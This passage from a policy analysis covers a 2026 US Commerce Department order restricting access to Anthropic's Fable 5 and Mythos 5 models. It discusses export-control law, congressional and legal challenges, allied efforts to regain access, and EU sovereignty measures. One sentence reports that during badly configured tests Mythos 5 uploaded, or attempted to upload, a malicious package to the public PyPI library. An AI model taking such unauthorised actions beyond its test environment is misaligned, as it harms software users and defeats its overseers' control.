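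That fairly describes hosted access to Fable 5, because users never see the model's weights, source code or design. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. The Harvard essay therefore calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with Fable 5 as a release of the model.

#### Commerce's best reply

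The government's strongest argument concerns distillation, in which a laboratory trains its own model on Fable 5's answers. The laboratory gains some of the abilities that make the weights valuable without obtaining the weights. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models, so it would struggle to dismiss the danger in court. Hoefer mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group would distil Mythos. Commerce can argue that access to the answers is access to the technology if enough answers amount to a copy.

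The rule on object code suggests otherwise, because the regulations leave object code out of the definition of a deemed export even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct source code from it. According to the Harvard essay, there is no reason to treat distillation differently. The order's scope is also hard to explain on this theory. Distillation requires a huge number of questions, so a limit on bulk use would address it, but Lutnick barred even a single question from a Belgian schoolteacher. He also left Claude Opus 4.8 and every competitor's model open to the same copying. Distillation is a good reason for Congress to pass a law on remote use, but it is weak evidence that existing law already covers it.

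#### Published software and sanctions law

Anthropic might also have invoked § 734.7, which exempts software that has been widely disseminated. It could not claim the exemption for its weights, which it has never published. But if Commerce pressed its broadest theory, that using a model amounts to receiving it, Anthropic could argue that it had already published Fable 5 by making it available to anyone who signed up. The argument would be weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

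The Harvard essay concludes that neither export control law nor sanctions law squarely supports what Lutnick did. Sanctions law looks more promising for the government in one respect, because the Treasury's sanctions against Russia already cover some cloud services. But those sanctions rest on a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which forbids controls on "informational materials", and these may include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

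### Four people under the order

The order covered, for example, a bank employee in Paris who used Fable 5 through her firm's account, both as a foreign person and as someone outside the United States. The legal basis for this is weak because no model weights leave the provider's servers, she receives no code, and France is not one of the countries whose military intelligence § 744.22 targets. Commerce would have a better case if the model had written her a working attack tool, but that would justify blocking the answer rather than her account.

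The order also covered a Canadian engineer who works with the weights at Anthropic's San Francisco office on a work visa. The government's case is strongest for him, because he receives the technology itself and his access can count as an export to Canada. Commerce would still have to explain how Canada is connected to the military intelligence of a listed country, a problem it would not have with a Chinese citizen in the same job. A foreign colleague in sales who only types questions into the finished model is legally in much the same position as the woman in Paris.

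The case of a US citizen living in London is less clear. Anthropic described the order as a ban on access by "any foreign national", which she isn't. But Lutnick's letter, as News Times quoted it, required a licence for exports "to any destination worldwide *or*" to any foreign person (emphasis added). Read literally, that covers users in London regardless of nationality. Commerce's legal argument would be even weaker here than for the Parisian, because it could not point to a foreign recipient and would have to argue that answering a question sends the model to Britain. Carrying a copy of the weights to London, however, would be an ordinary export.

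The order did not cover a Mexican citizen with permanent residence in Texas, because the regulations treat permanent residents like citizens for this purpose and nothing leaves the country when she uses the model at home. Commerce claimed no power over her access, and she lost it only because the shutdown was worldwide. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that they could be responsible for deemed exports if foreign staff reached a controlled model through the company's internal tools. A company incorporated abroad also counts as a foreign person, so the order could have covered a German firm's account in Houston even if only Texans used it.

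Most of the people the order was meant to exclude were in the same position as the bank employee, so Commerce's case was strongest for a small group of engineers and weak for nearly everyone else.

### Questions from Congress and a lawsuit

Six days after the order, House Democrats Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu and Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin sent Lutnick twelve questions. In *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked for the factual basis of the supposed military-intelligence risk and the technical tests behind it. They asked whether the department had followed the notice procedure in § 4817 and, if not, what entitled it to skip that step. They also asked who would decide on restoring access, by what criteria, and whether other developers had received or would receive similar letters. They requested answers by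 26 June.

One of their questions was whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities as Fable 5. Hoefer explains that this matters because a government could apply either of two standards. It could restrict a model only when the model gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, or it could restrict any model with a dangerous ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's defence assumed the narrower standard. A serious argument for the broader one is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread, and waiting for proof that it is new may mean acting too late. The broader standard is also easier for officials to apply, since they need not track what every other model can do. But under it, foreign customers could expect many more interruptions, because nearly every frontier model has some ability that could qualify. Lutnick has not explained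 which standard he used.

The only known court challenge came from Legion LegalTech, the start-up that had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it filed *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States*, asking a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, and said it would also seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and interfered with Legion's contractual right to use the model. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials. Legion has since dropped the suit, and Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Courts might also never rule on a later order that ends within weeks.

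Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, defended the order at a House budget hearing in July. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had prompted it. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether BIS had done that analysis itself, he referred them to CAISI, the department's testing centre, which, according to Anthropic, found the safeguards extraordinarily strong.

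S&P Global (2026) reported that Kessler confirmed no interagency review had taken place and said none was required. He explained that an is-informed letter does not necessarily go through the same process as a licence. That is a reasonable answer for § 744.22, but it does not cover § 4817, which Lutnick had also cited and which has its own procedure.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly made major policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler expected more rules on the release of frontier models, but told another member that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". For now, he pointed to the president's June executive order, which lets developers voluntarily show the government new models up to 30 days before release. He added that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they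 did not take that route. The R Street Institute had already noted that the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. Kessler's remark suggests that a company which declines the voluntary review may need a licence anyway.

### Could it happen again?

Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June and told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" to export the Mythos or Fable models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). This ended the requirement but did not settle whether BIS had the authority to impose it. The provisions he cited are still in force, and the department has published no criteria for applying them to a model. The R Street Institute warned in June that this administration or a later one could use the same tool against any laboratory it found inconvenient.

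Commerce's one major AI measure since then is the November chip rule, which took effect on the 19th. It closes a loophole through which Chinese companies rented American processors in other countries. Under the new § 744.24, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a measure on remote access to "chips and servers" and did not mention access to models.

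The design of this rule supports the critics of the June order. BIS wanted to restrict a remote service, and it did so mainly by controlling hardware shipments. If remote use had already been an export, BIS could have required a licence for the service directly. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the rule considerably narrows the old exemption for cloud services but does not abolish it. BIS also deleted most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, including the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The published list therefore gives companies even less guidance than before on whether their next model will need an export licence.

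Congress may give BIS the power it lacks. The Remote Access Security Act would extend the Export Control Reform Act to remote access, so that BIS could require licences for it and punish violations. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January, five months before the Fable order (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Its supporters were mainly concerned about Chinese firms using American chips through the cloud. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026) and was still pending on 25 June, when the advocacy group FDD Action endorsed it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

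Rozenshtein treats the bill as evidence about existing law, since the House evidently thought it necessary. The Senate sponsors, Republican Dave McCormick and Democrat Ron Wyden, made a similar point when they introduced their version. The 2018 act "does not explicitly address" remote access, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from McCormick's office. This is good evidence but not conclusive, because legislators also pass laws to remove doubts about existing powers. If the bill became law, the bank employee in Paris would lose her best argument. Commerce would still have to bring the model itself under control, but would no longer have to show that using it was an export.

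Other bills would avoid export law and let the government block a dangerous model for everyone. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined this power with a duty of care for AI companies and would have overridden state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). By early December, there were three proposals more developed than that draft, compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a new regulator inside the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

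| Proposal | Who would test models | What the government could block |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Release of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous; it could also limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Release of any advanced model without prior approval |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Dangerous models, though without binding federal safety standards |

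The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three bills and is the only one with sponsors from both parties. Its evaluators would test models even before a company used them internally. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the act became law, while most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

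A law of this kind would help foreign customers somewhat, because the government would have to judge a model by its dangers. Officials would also have a reason to be careful, since a block would affect American voters and companies as much as anyone in Europe. But a model that Washington had blocked would be just as unavailable in Paris as Fable 5 was in June. Hashim and colleagues also don't mention any provision that would remove the export powers Lutnick used. Commerce could therefore still send another company the same kind of letter, and the company would probably do as Anthropic did and switch the model off before arguing about the law.

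## How allied governments sought access to the restricted models

Allied governments responded to the June order mainly by asking Washington and Anthropic for access. In Europe, an official British body was already testing Anthropic's cyber models when the order arrived, while the European Union was still negotiating the terms of an offer of access.

### Who had access before June

Most of the organisations that tested Mythos Preview in April were American, but Britain's AI Security Institute was an exception, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*. Anthropic later widened the programme to about 200 organisations. Rose, Rinke and Payne's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* cites a company statement that these included healthcare, communications, power and water bodies in "more than 15 countries", some of them presumably European. Techzine's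 *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* also lists NATO among the organisations.

No EU institution was using the model, though ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the obvious candidate. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that in May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups asked the Commission to get ENISA access and warned that EU rules were not ready for a new generation of AI hacking tools. A parliamentary committee invited Anthropic to a public hearing, but the company declined, citing short notice.

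OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its own new model, IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that once the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers in August, the Commission would make sure it received Mythos "if needed".

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. ENISA would be the first EU body to join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). But the EU first had to set up a secure way of using the model, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency had no active access yet (Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*). A source told Agence Europe that the priority was to agree on terms for "secure access" (*Anthropic offers ENISA access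 to its Mythos model*).

One open question was how much access Anthropic could have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to a Financial Times report cited by heise online. The worry is reasonable, because an agency that checks its software with a hosted model has to show that software, including any undiscovered vulnerabilities, to a foreign company.

The order came two weeks after the San Francisco meeting. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) describes ENISA as cut off, though the agency had only been offered access and did not yet have it. Some early testers kept access to Mythos Preview, the April version, which the order did not name. The two companies that confirmed this, Cisco and the industrial-security firm Dragos, are both American.

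### Britain asks for an exemption

Downing Street spent the weekend after the order lobbying the White House to restore British access. An anonymous source close to President Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of special treatment, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that officials also indicated any relaxation would probably apply worldwide rather than to chosen allies. Britain got no exemption, and Fable 5 returned in all countries at the same time.

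The refusal may not have reflected hostility to Britain. City AM reported that the original aim was to make Anthropic withdraw the models entirely while officials assessed them, and an exemption for an ally would have defeated that aim. An exemption would also have been hard to apply to Fable 5, because Anthropic could not tell which users were British, just as it could not tell which were American. But it would have been practical to exempt named British organisations using Mythos 5, as Washington did for American organisations later in the month.

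Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the ban had consequences for defence, since drones, counter-drone systems and cybersecurity now use the most capable models. He called for more "sovereign AI capability". The Next Web reported that British hospitals and financial firms lost tools they had built into their work, but the model had been out for only three days, so few of them can have depended on it heavily.

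The refusal probably worried British ministers more than the immediate loss of access. Their institute had been testing Anthropic's models since the spring, and the company had good reason to want its British customers back, but neither fact gave Britain any influence over the Commerce Department.

### The trusted-partner plan at Évian

G7 leaders met at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. On the Sunday before, during a visit to Ireland, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis, during which he had run the Bank of Canada. He saw "similar things in terms of model risk" in the world's dependence on a few AI models, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. He called for diversification, saying that nobody had done anything wrong but "we will have done something wrong if we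 just accept this" (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*).

The comparison with banks works well for concentration, because organisations that rely on the same supplier all lose the service at once, much as closely linked banks got into trouble together. The causes are less alike, since the banks failed because of their own losses, while Fable 5 was running normally until a government intervened. Diversifying among American suppliers alone would therefore not be enough.

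At the opening dinner on Monday, several delegations talked with American representatives, mainly Lutnick, about letting "trusted partners" use advanced American models even while other foreigners could not. One diplomat told Rose and colleagues that these partners might be countries or companies. If Washington trusted Britain as a country, a small security firm in Leeds might qualify automatically, but if it trusted only listed companies, the firm would have to persuade American officials to include it. The White House said only that it had "an open line of communication with our allies".

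French President Emmanuel Macron made the most forceful public case after a lunch with AI executives on Wednesday. According to Newsday (2026), he welcomed American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous but called the order a "strictly nationalist" reaction. He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their services were suddenly switched off. He wanted the countries' security agencies to cooperate first, and promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down.

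Macron also discussed options for access with Amodei, according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a US-led alliance to set rules for AI (Constantin, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, 2026). At the lunch, Amodei urged the leaders to resist the temptation to fragment (Clubic, *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, 2026). Such an alliance might have made access more predictable for allies, but it would have left the United States in charge.

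The summit produced no binding agreement on access. In their joint statement, the leaders promised closer coordination and asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, 2026, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). Macron said he expected progress on broadening access (Euronext, *Macron says he expects progress*). By five days after the summit, European and American officials had discussed the scheme, but Washington had made no commitment (Chandler, 2026, *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies*).

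The scheme seems to have gone no further, and no G7 government appears to have announced one by early December. It became less urgent when Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and the EU went back to negotiating with the companies over individual models.

The American AI Exports Program is meant to spread American AI abroad, not to give allied governments access to restricted models. Selected groups of companies can get financing, preferential export licensing and government help in winning foreign deals, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026). A foreign customer might get a licensed product sooner, but would depend on an American supplier just as much as before.

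### The American list and the limits on GPT-5.6

Lutnick's 26 June list of "trusted partners" allowed to use Mythos 5 again does not seem to have included any allies. Every published description of the list, including Euronews' *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations* (2026), refers to American organisations, and no foreign body is known to have been on it. Lutnick also cleared the listed organisations' foreign employees, so even though the French government could not use the model, a French engineer at a listed American bank could.

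Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations even after Lutnick withdrew the export controls four days later, Techzine reported. Anthropic and the administration continued to work on Project Glasswing, which the company had said would add 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. But the Commerce Department kept the power to pull back access, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

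Regnier said the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic, and that it had OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. The EU also had a delegation in the United States preparing a regular dialogue on technology, which officials expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. The EU and several European governments were waiting for permission to use the best American cyber model a week after joining Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other inputs for AI. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't".

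OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June put its customers in a similar position. The US government had approved all of the roughly 20 companies that got the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not to such a small group. On 25 June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. The company's public announcement, *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, did not mention approval and said only that the government knew who the partners were.

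The limits lasted 13 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after CAISI ran further tests. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" (*Scoop*, 2026). A White House official denied this, saying that "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

The official was formally right, because Trump's June executive order rules out mandatory licensing. But OpenAI had just seen what happened when Anthropic refused to withdraw a model voluntarily. It made little difference to a customer in Berlin whether the delay came from an order or from a request OpenAI felt unable to refuse.

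According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the executive order also provides for the US government to see the most capable models before any other trusted partner, and a classified threshold determines which models qualify. Allies may therefore find it hard to predict which models will reach them late.

### How ENISA obtained Mythos 5

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). Selected partners had by then been using the model for three months (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026). OpenAI provided access more quickly. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, and had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman,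 *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

ENISA can use Mythos 5 only for defence, Techzine reported. This presumably lets it study the model's capabilities and look for flaws that Europeans need to fix. The agency did not receive Mythos 5.1, a version with stronger cyber and biology skills that Anthropic launched on 1 September for verified organisations, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). An insider told Techzine that Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the first foreign testers of the original Mythos, had not received 5.1 either.

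Neither side has said which safeguards are active in ENISA's copy, which The Next Web points out matters because different configurations can give different results. If the filters are strict, ENISA will learn less about what an attacker without filters could do. It is also unclear from the public statements whether ENISA may run the model on software belonging to national governments, hospitals or power companies. If it may not, the organisations most in need of protection will gain very little, even though the agency will learn a lot about Mythos.

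The export order explains only part of the delay, because ENISA waited another ten weeks after the order ended on 30 June. Anthropic still needed to work with the US government on access for foreign partners, and the EU had to agree on security arrangements. Those arrangements warranted some care, given that four of Anthropic's models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, as the company disclosed on 9 September. According to The Next Web, one of them, Mythos 5, had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library, although BDM describes only an attempt.

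OpenAI's speed suggests that the EU can start working with a powerful model quickly when the developer is willing. But the comparison is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because ENISA had already worked with several OpenAI models by September.

Legal pressure may also have helped. The AI Act's rules for the riskiest general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August, and the Commission had already threatened to use them. BDM and The Next Web connect ENISA's tests with Article 55 of the act, but that article mainly sets out duties for developers. Article 92 gives the Commission the power to evaluate models. Regnier attributed the result to "constructive" engagement with Anthropic, so ENISA probably got the model by agreement. The Commission has not said whether the threat of enforcement helped secure that agreement.

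The Commission and ENISA are drawing up a plan for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, built with the Commission's Joint Research Centre and due by the end of 2026. The platform should shorten the next negotiation, since the EU will already have somewhere safe to test a model, but the EU will still need the cooperation of the developer and, in practice, the US government.

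### What negotiated access is worth

Governments can get a better model sooner by negotiating than through any other policy. ENISA went from an offer to a working copy of Mythos 5 in just over three months, despite an export ban during that time. Building a comparable model in Europe would take much longer and cost far more.

Negotiated access that Washington can revoke works well for security testing but poorly for services that must run without interruption. If a power company spends a month with Mythos 5 and repairs the security flaws it finds, the repairs remain even if Washington then cuts off the model. The company will miss new ones in its next software update, but it is still safer than it was. A hospital that uses a hosted model to sort its patients' records every day has no such lasting benefit, and the sorting stops when access ends.

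The arrangement gives the United States leverage even when the access is for security testing. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* argues that a trusted-partner system would rank the allies and let Washington decide who may use a model, in which fields and under what conditions. A government that fears losing its place in that ranking might hesitate to enforce its own technology laws against American companies. Regnier told Americans in July that European legislation was "not up for negotiation", but the Commission has not yet had to choose between enforcing a law and keeping access to a model it needs.

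Macron's warning about the value of American companies points to a limit on this leverage. Every interruption gives foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere, so Washington risks hurting American companies when it uses its power. That risk did not prevent the June order, however, and pressure from Congress and American industry probably did more to end it than pleas from abroad.

Negotiated access also has to be renewed with every model. ENISA was already a version behind on the day the Commission announced that it had negotiated access, and Britain's institute did not get the latest version despite starting early. The AI Act gives the EU a legal claim to access if negotiations fail. But if the Commission demanded a model that Washington had forbidden Anthropic to export, the company would have to break either EU or US law, and in June it obeyed the US order within hours.

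### When companies hold models back

In April, two months before the export order, Anthropic itself limited Mythos to selected customers because the model could outdo human experts at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, Gillies and Ma reported. According to BDM, the company showed the same caution when it kept Mythos 5.1 for verified organisations after the export controls ended.

Allies may object less to a company withholding a model from everyone than to the June order, because the company then treats foreign and American customers alike. But the company's decision would be harder to change through negotiation, since even a firm agreement with Washington would not oblige a company to release a model it considers dangerous. If the company instead shares the model with a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos, foreign governments have to compete for access.

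A government without access to a restricted model still needs to know what the model can do, because its own networks may have the flaws the model finds. If an unreleased American model found a weakness in the encryption that banks use, ENISA could not count on an older model such as Mythos 5 to find it too, and European banks would depend on the developer or Washington for a warning.

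## The European Union's policy response

On 3 June 2026, nine days before Lutnick's letter, the European Commission proposed a package of measures to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology. Many politicians who called for action after the order were asking for something the Commission had already proposed, which makes it hard to tell what the block changed. France and Germany promised more money in the months that followed, and France's domestic intelligence agency decided to drop an American supplier. But the EU's main proposed law on cloud services and AI had not been adopted by late November.

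### The first days

The Commission's reaction was restrained. On Sunday 14 June its spokesman Regnier called the security risks of powerful new models a "shared challenge" and said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). He objected that Washington had shut out its allies, but did not dispute that a government might restrict a dangerous model. The Commission was studying the effects on European users and thought existing EU laws on AI and cybersecurity could help it manage the risks, but Regnier promised no new measures.

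Liberal members of the European Parliament were angrier. In Renew Europe's *The suspension of access to Anthropic's frontier AI models* (2026), a press release of 15 June, the Dutch member Bart Groothuis complained that software everywhere is vulnerable but only Americans could now deal with the danger. He said Europe needed its own language models and open-weight models "or face digital colonization". His French colleague Christophe Grudler wanted Europe to mobilise billions of euros for its own AI industry.

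In France, which elects a president in 2027, candidates across the political spectrum took up the subject. Rennolds reported that Bruno Retailleau, a candidate, and Édouard Philippe, a former prime minister, warned that others could "unplug" a country that relied on foreign AI. Retailleau thought France could compete because it had nuclear power, good engineers and companies such as Mistral and the cloud provider OVHcloud. Benjamin Haddad, the minister for Europe, asked for more investment and more support for European innovators. In the Netherlands, the far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted his "Claude Fable 5 back" and called for faster work on Dutch models.

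In the French National Assembly on 16 June, Albertini (*Intelligence artificielle française et européenne*, 2026) asked the government which sovereign solutions France could rely on the next time a foreign power cut off its access to AI. Roland Lescure, the economy minister, replied that the order might well backfire, since it had forced companies everywhere, including American ones, to do without the model. He promised more investment in French and European AI but did not name a model that French users could switch to.

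The European AI Forum's *No surprise, no wake-up call* (2026) demanded an immediate summit on AI sovereignty. The news site Electron Libre criticized such calls, arguing that Europe already had plenty of strategies, plans and rhetoric but lacked technological results.

### The Tech Sovereignty package

The package combines two proposed laws with two strategies, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

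| Part | Main purpose | Headline sum |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and AI Development Act (law) | More data centres; common rules for buying sovereign cloud services | €200 billion for data centres by 2036; €100 billion for cloud, AI and gigafactories |
| Chips Act 2.0 (law) | Support for designing and making advanced chips | An additional €120 billion |
| Open Source Strategy | Support for open-source software | €2 billion over seven years |
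| Roadmap for digitalisation and AI in energy | Digital technology and AI in the energy system | None given |

The digital policy think tank Open Future lists these sums in *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) and notes that most are mobilisation targets. The Commission hopes public and private investors will together spend this much, but it has not set the money aside.

For chips, the main practical change would be faster permits. The new act would limit the time for granting them to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). This would help companies that already want to build factories in Europe, but it would not give them customers or the skills to make the most advanced processors.

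The Cloud and AI Development Act is more relevant to the problem that arose in June. Virkkunen (2026), the Commission vice-president responsible for the subject, told Parliament in March that the act aimed to triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2030 and to meet the EU's needs by 2035. According to the legislative tracker BILL (2026), the act would require governments to designate "acceleration zones" where data centres could be built faster and to give developers a single place to get information.

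The act would also change how public bodies buy cloud services. It would define four "Union assurance levels" for sovereign services, and providers would show which level they met through a self-assessment or an independent audit. Before buying a service, a public body would assess the risks. It would then choose among providers that met the minimum level for that kind of work, and would have to consider how much value the purchase added within the EU. The purchasing rules would not apply to private buyers such as banks.

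Critics disagree about whether these rules are too strict or too weak. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several European organisations support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The Commission itself made the same complaint about Washington in June.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report by Irion and Open Future's Zuzanna Warso, concludes that the act is "likely to preserve the status quo". The Commission presents dependence on foreign providers as a question of sovereignty, but the proposal treats it as one of information security. An American cloud service may be well protected against hackers and still have to obey a US government order. Irion and Warso also object to the legal threshold of contributing to "the preservation of public order", which they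 think effectively excludes some public-sector activities. If they are right, many ministries could meet the new rules without changing supplier.

The French AI and Digital Council also thought the EU was doing too little to create demand. It approved of the Commission's work on supply but wanted a preference for European products in public purchasing, tax or regulatory incentives, and rules that made it easier to switch providers. These measures could help European companies more than a subsidy, because a subsidised data centre will eventually close if it has no customers.

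Even a strict version of the act would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because it deals mainly with the computers that run models, not with who controls the models. The act could make it easier for a public hospital to run a substitute on servers outside the US government's control. That would help a lot if a good enough substitute existed, but the act does not provide one.

#### Older than the block

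The Commission had been working on the act for well over a year. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended it in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. A consultation began in April 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. By December, *Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2025) had briefed members of Parliament on the forthcoming proposal. Virkkunen's March answer already included the data-centre target and the plan for common criteria for sovereign cloud services.

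The EU's programme of public computing centres also predates the block. The Brussels Times' *EU marks AI plan progress, from gigafactory ambitions to streamlined rules* counted 19 "AI factories", which give researchers and start-ups access to computing power on or near Europe's supercomputers. The Commission also plans much larger sites, called "gigafactories", and had received 76 expressions of interest covering 60 sites in 16 countries. These are not commitments to build, but they show that companies and governments were already looking for sites before the block gave them another reason to do so.

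The block does not seem to have sped up the legislation much. The European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) explains that Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must agree on the cloud act as equals. Parliament's research service still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) described a push by members of Parliament to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers. There is no sign that the Chips Act 2.0 is further along. Until the two laws pass, public buyers cannot apply the new assurance levels, and developers cannot rely on the new deadlines.

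### The French plan of 16 June

France acted much faster than the EU, at least in its announcements. On Tuesday 16 June, four days after the order, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu promised an additional €655 million in public AI investment, as franceinfo's *La France va investir 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires* (2026) reported. The money would go through France 2030, an existing investment programme, to computing power, research, companies and industry. Lecornu said France should not depend on the goodwill of partners capable of "turning off the access tap", according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools* (2026).

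The sum is useful but small for the purpose. Mistral alone raised about €1.7 billion from investors in September 2025, more than twice as much. It is also unclear how much of the plan had firm funding in June. When the deputy Balanant (2026) asked about AI in the National Assembly that day, the government replied that the prime minister's announcements would be a matter for the following year's budget, among other things.

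The plan also covered the state's own use of AI. The government would start giving one million of its 2.6 million civil servants a chatbot called the Assistant, which runs on Mistral's models. It had already tried the tool on 10,000 officials. Installation would cost around €700,000, or 70 cents per official, which probably excludes much of the cost of running the service. One aim was to stop officials from secretly using unapproved AI tools. The civil service minister, David Amiel, explained the plan to Imperatrice (2026), whose *ChatGPT interdit aux fonctionnaires* describes a ban, meant to protect sensitive data, on officials using tools such as ChatGPT.

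The justice and interior ministries would get access to GenIAl, an AI portal the armed forces already used, to process sensitive data and speed up visa applications. The national health insurance website would gain an AI assistant for patients. These are mostly routine office tasks, so they are a sensible place to start replacing American systems, but these tools would not fill the gap Mythos 5 left in cybersecurity.

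Lecornu also announced that the DGSI, the domestic intelligence agency, would end its contract with Palantir, an American data analysis software company, and that the French company ChapsVision would take over. Lescure told the National Assembly that France must depend only on itself for uses as sensitive as defence.

Three days later the armed forces ministry declared military AI an essential security interest of the nation. The Ministère des Armées' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) cites the rapid change of the battlefield and the need to be ready for a high-intensity conflict by 2030. EU law lets governments depart from the usual procurement rules to protect such interests, so the declaration could make it easier for the ministry to choose French suppliers.

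### The German steps

Germany's first reactions included more warnings than funding. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said that a country that did not help to shape the technology "could very quickly end up among the victims" (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*). The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and the French institute Inria were about to sign an agreement for a joint AI centre, which would have offices from July and start work by the end of the year. DFKI described this as a first step towards catching up, but the talks had probably begun before the US order, since two public institutes rarely negotiate a joint centre in a week.

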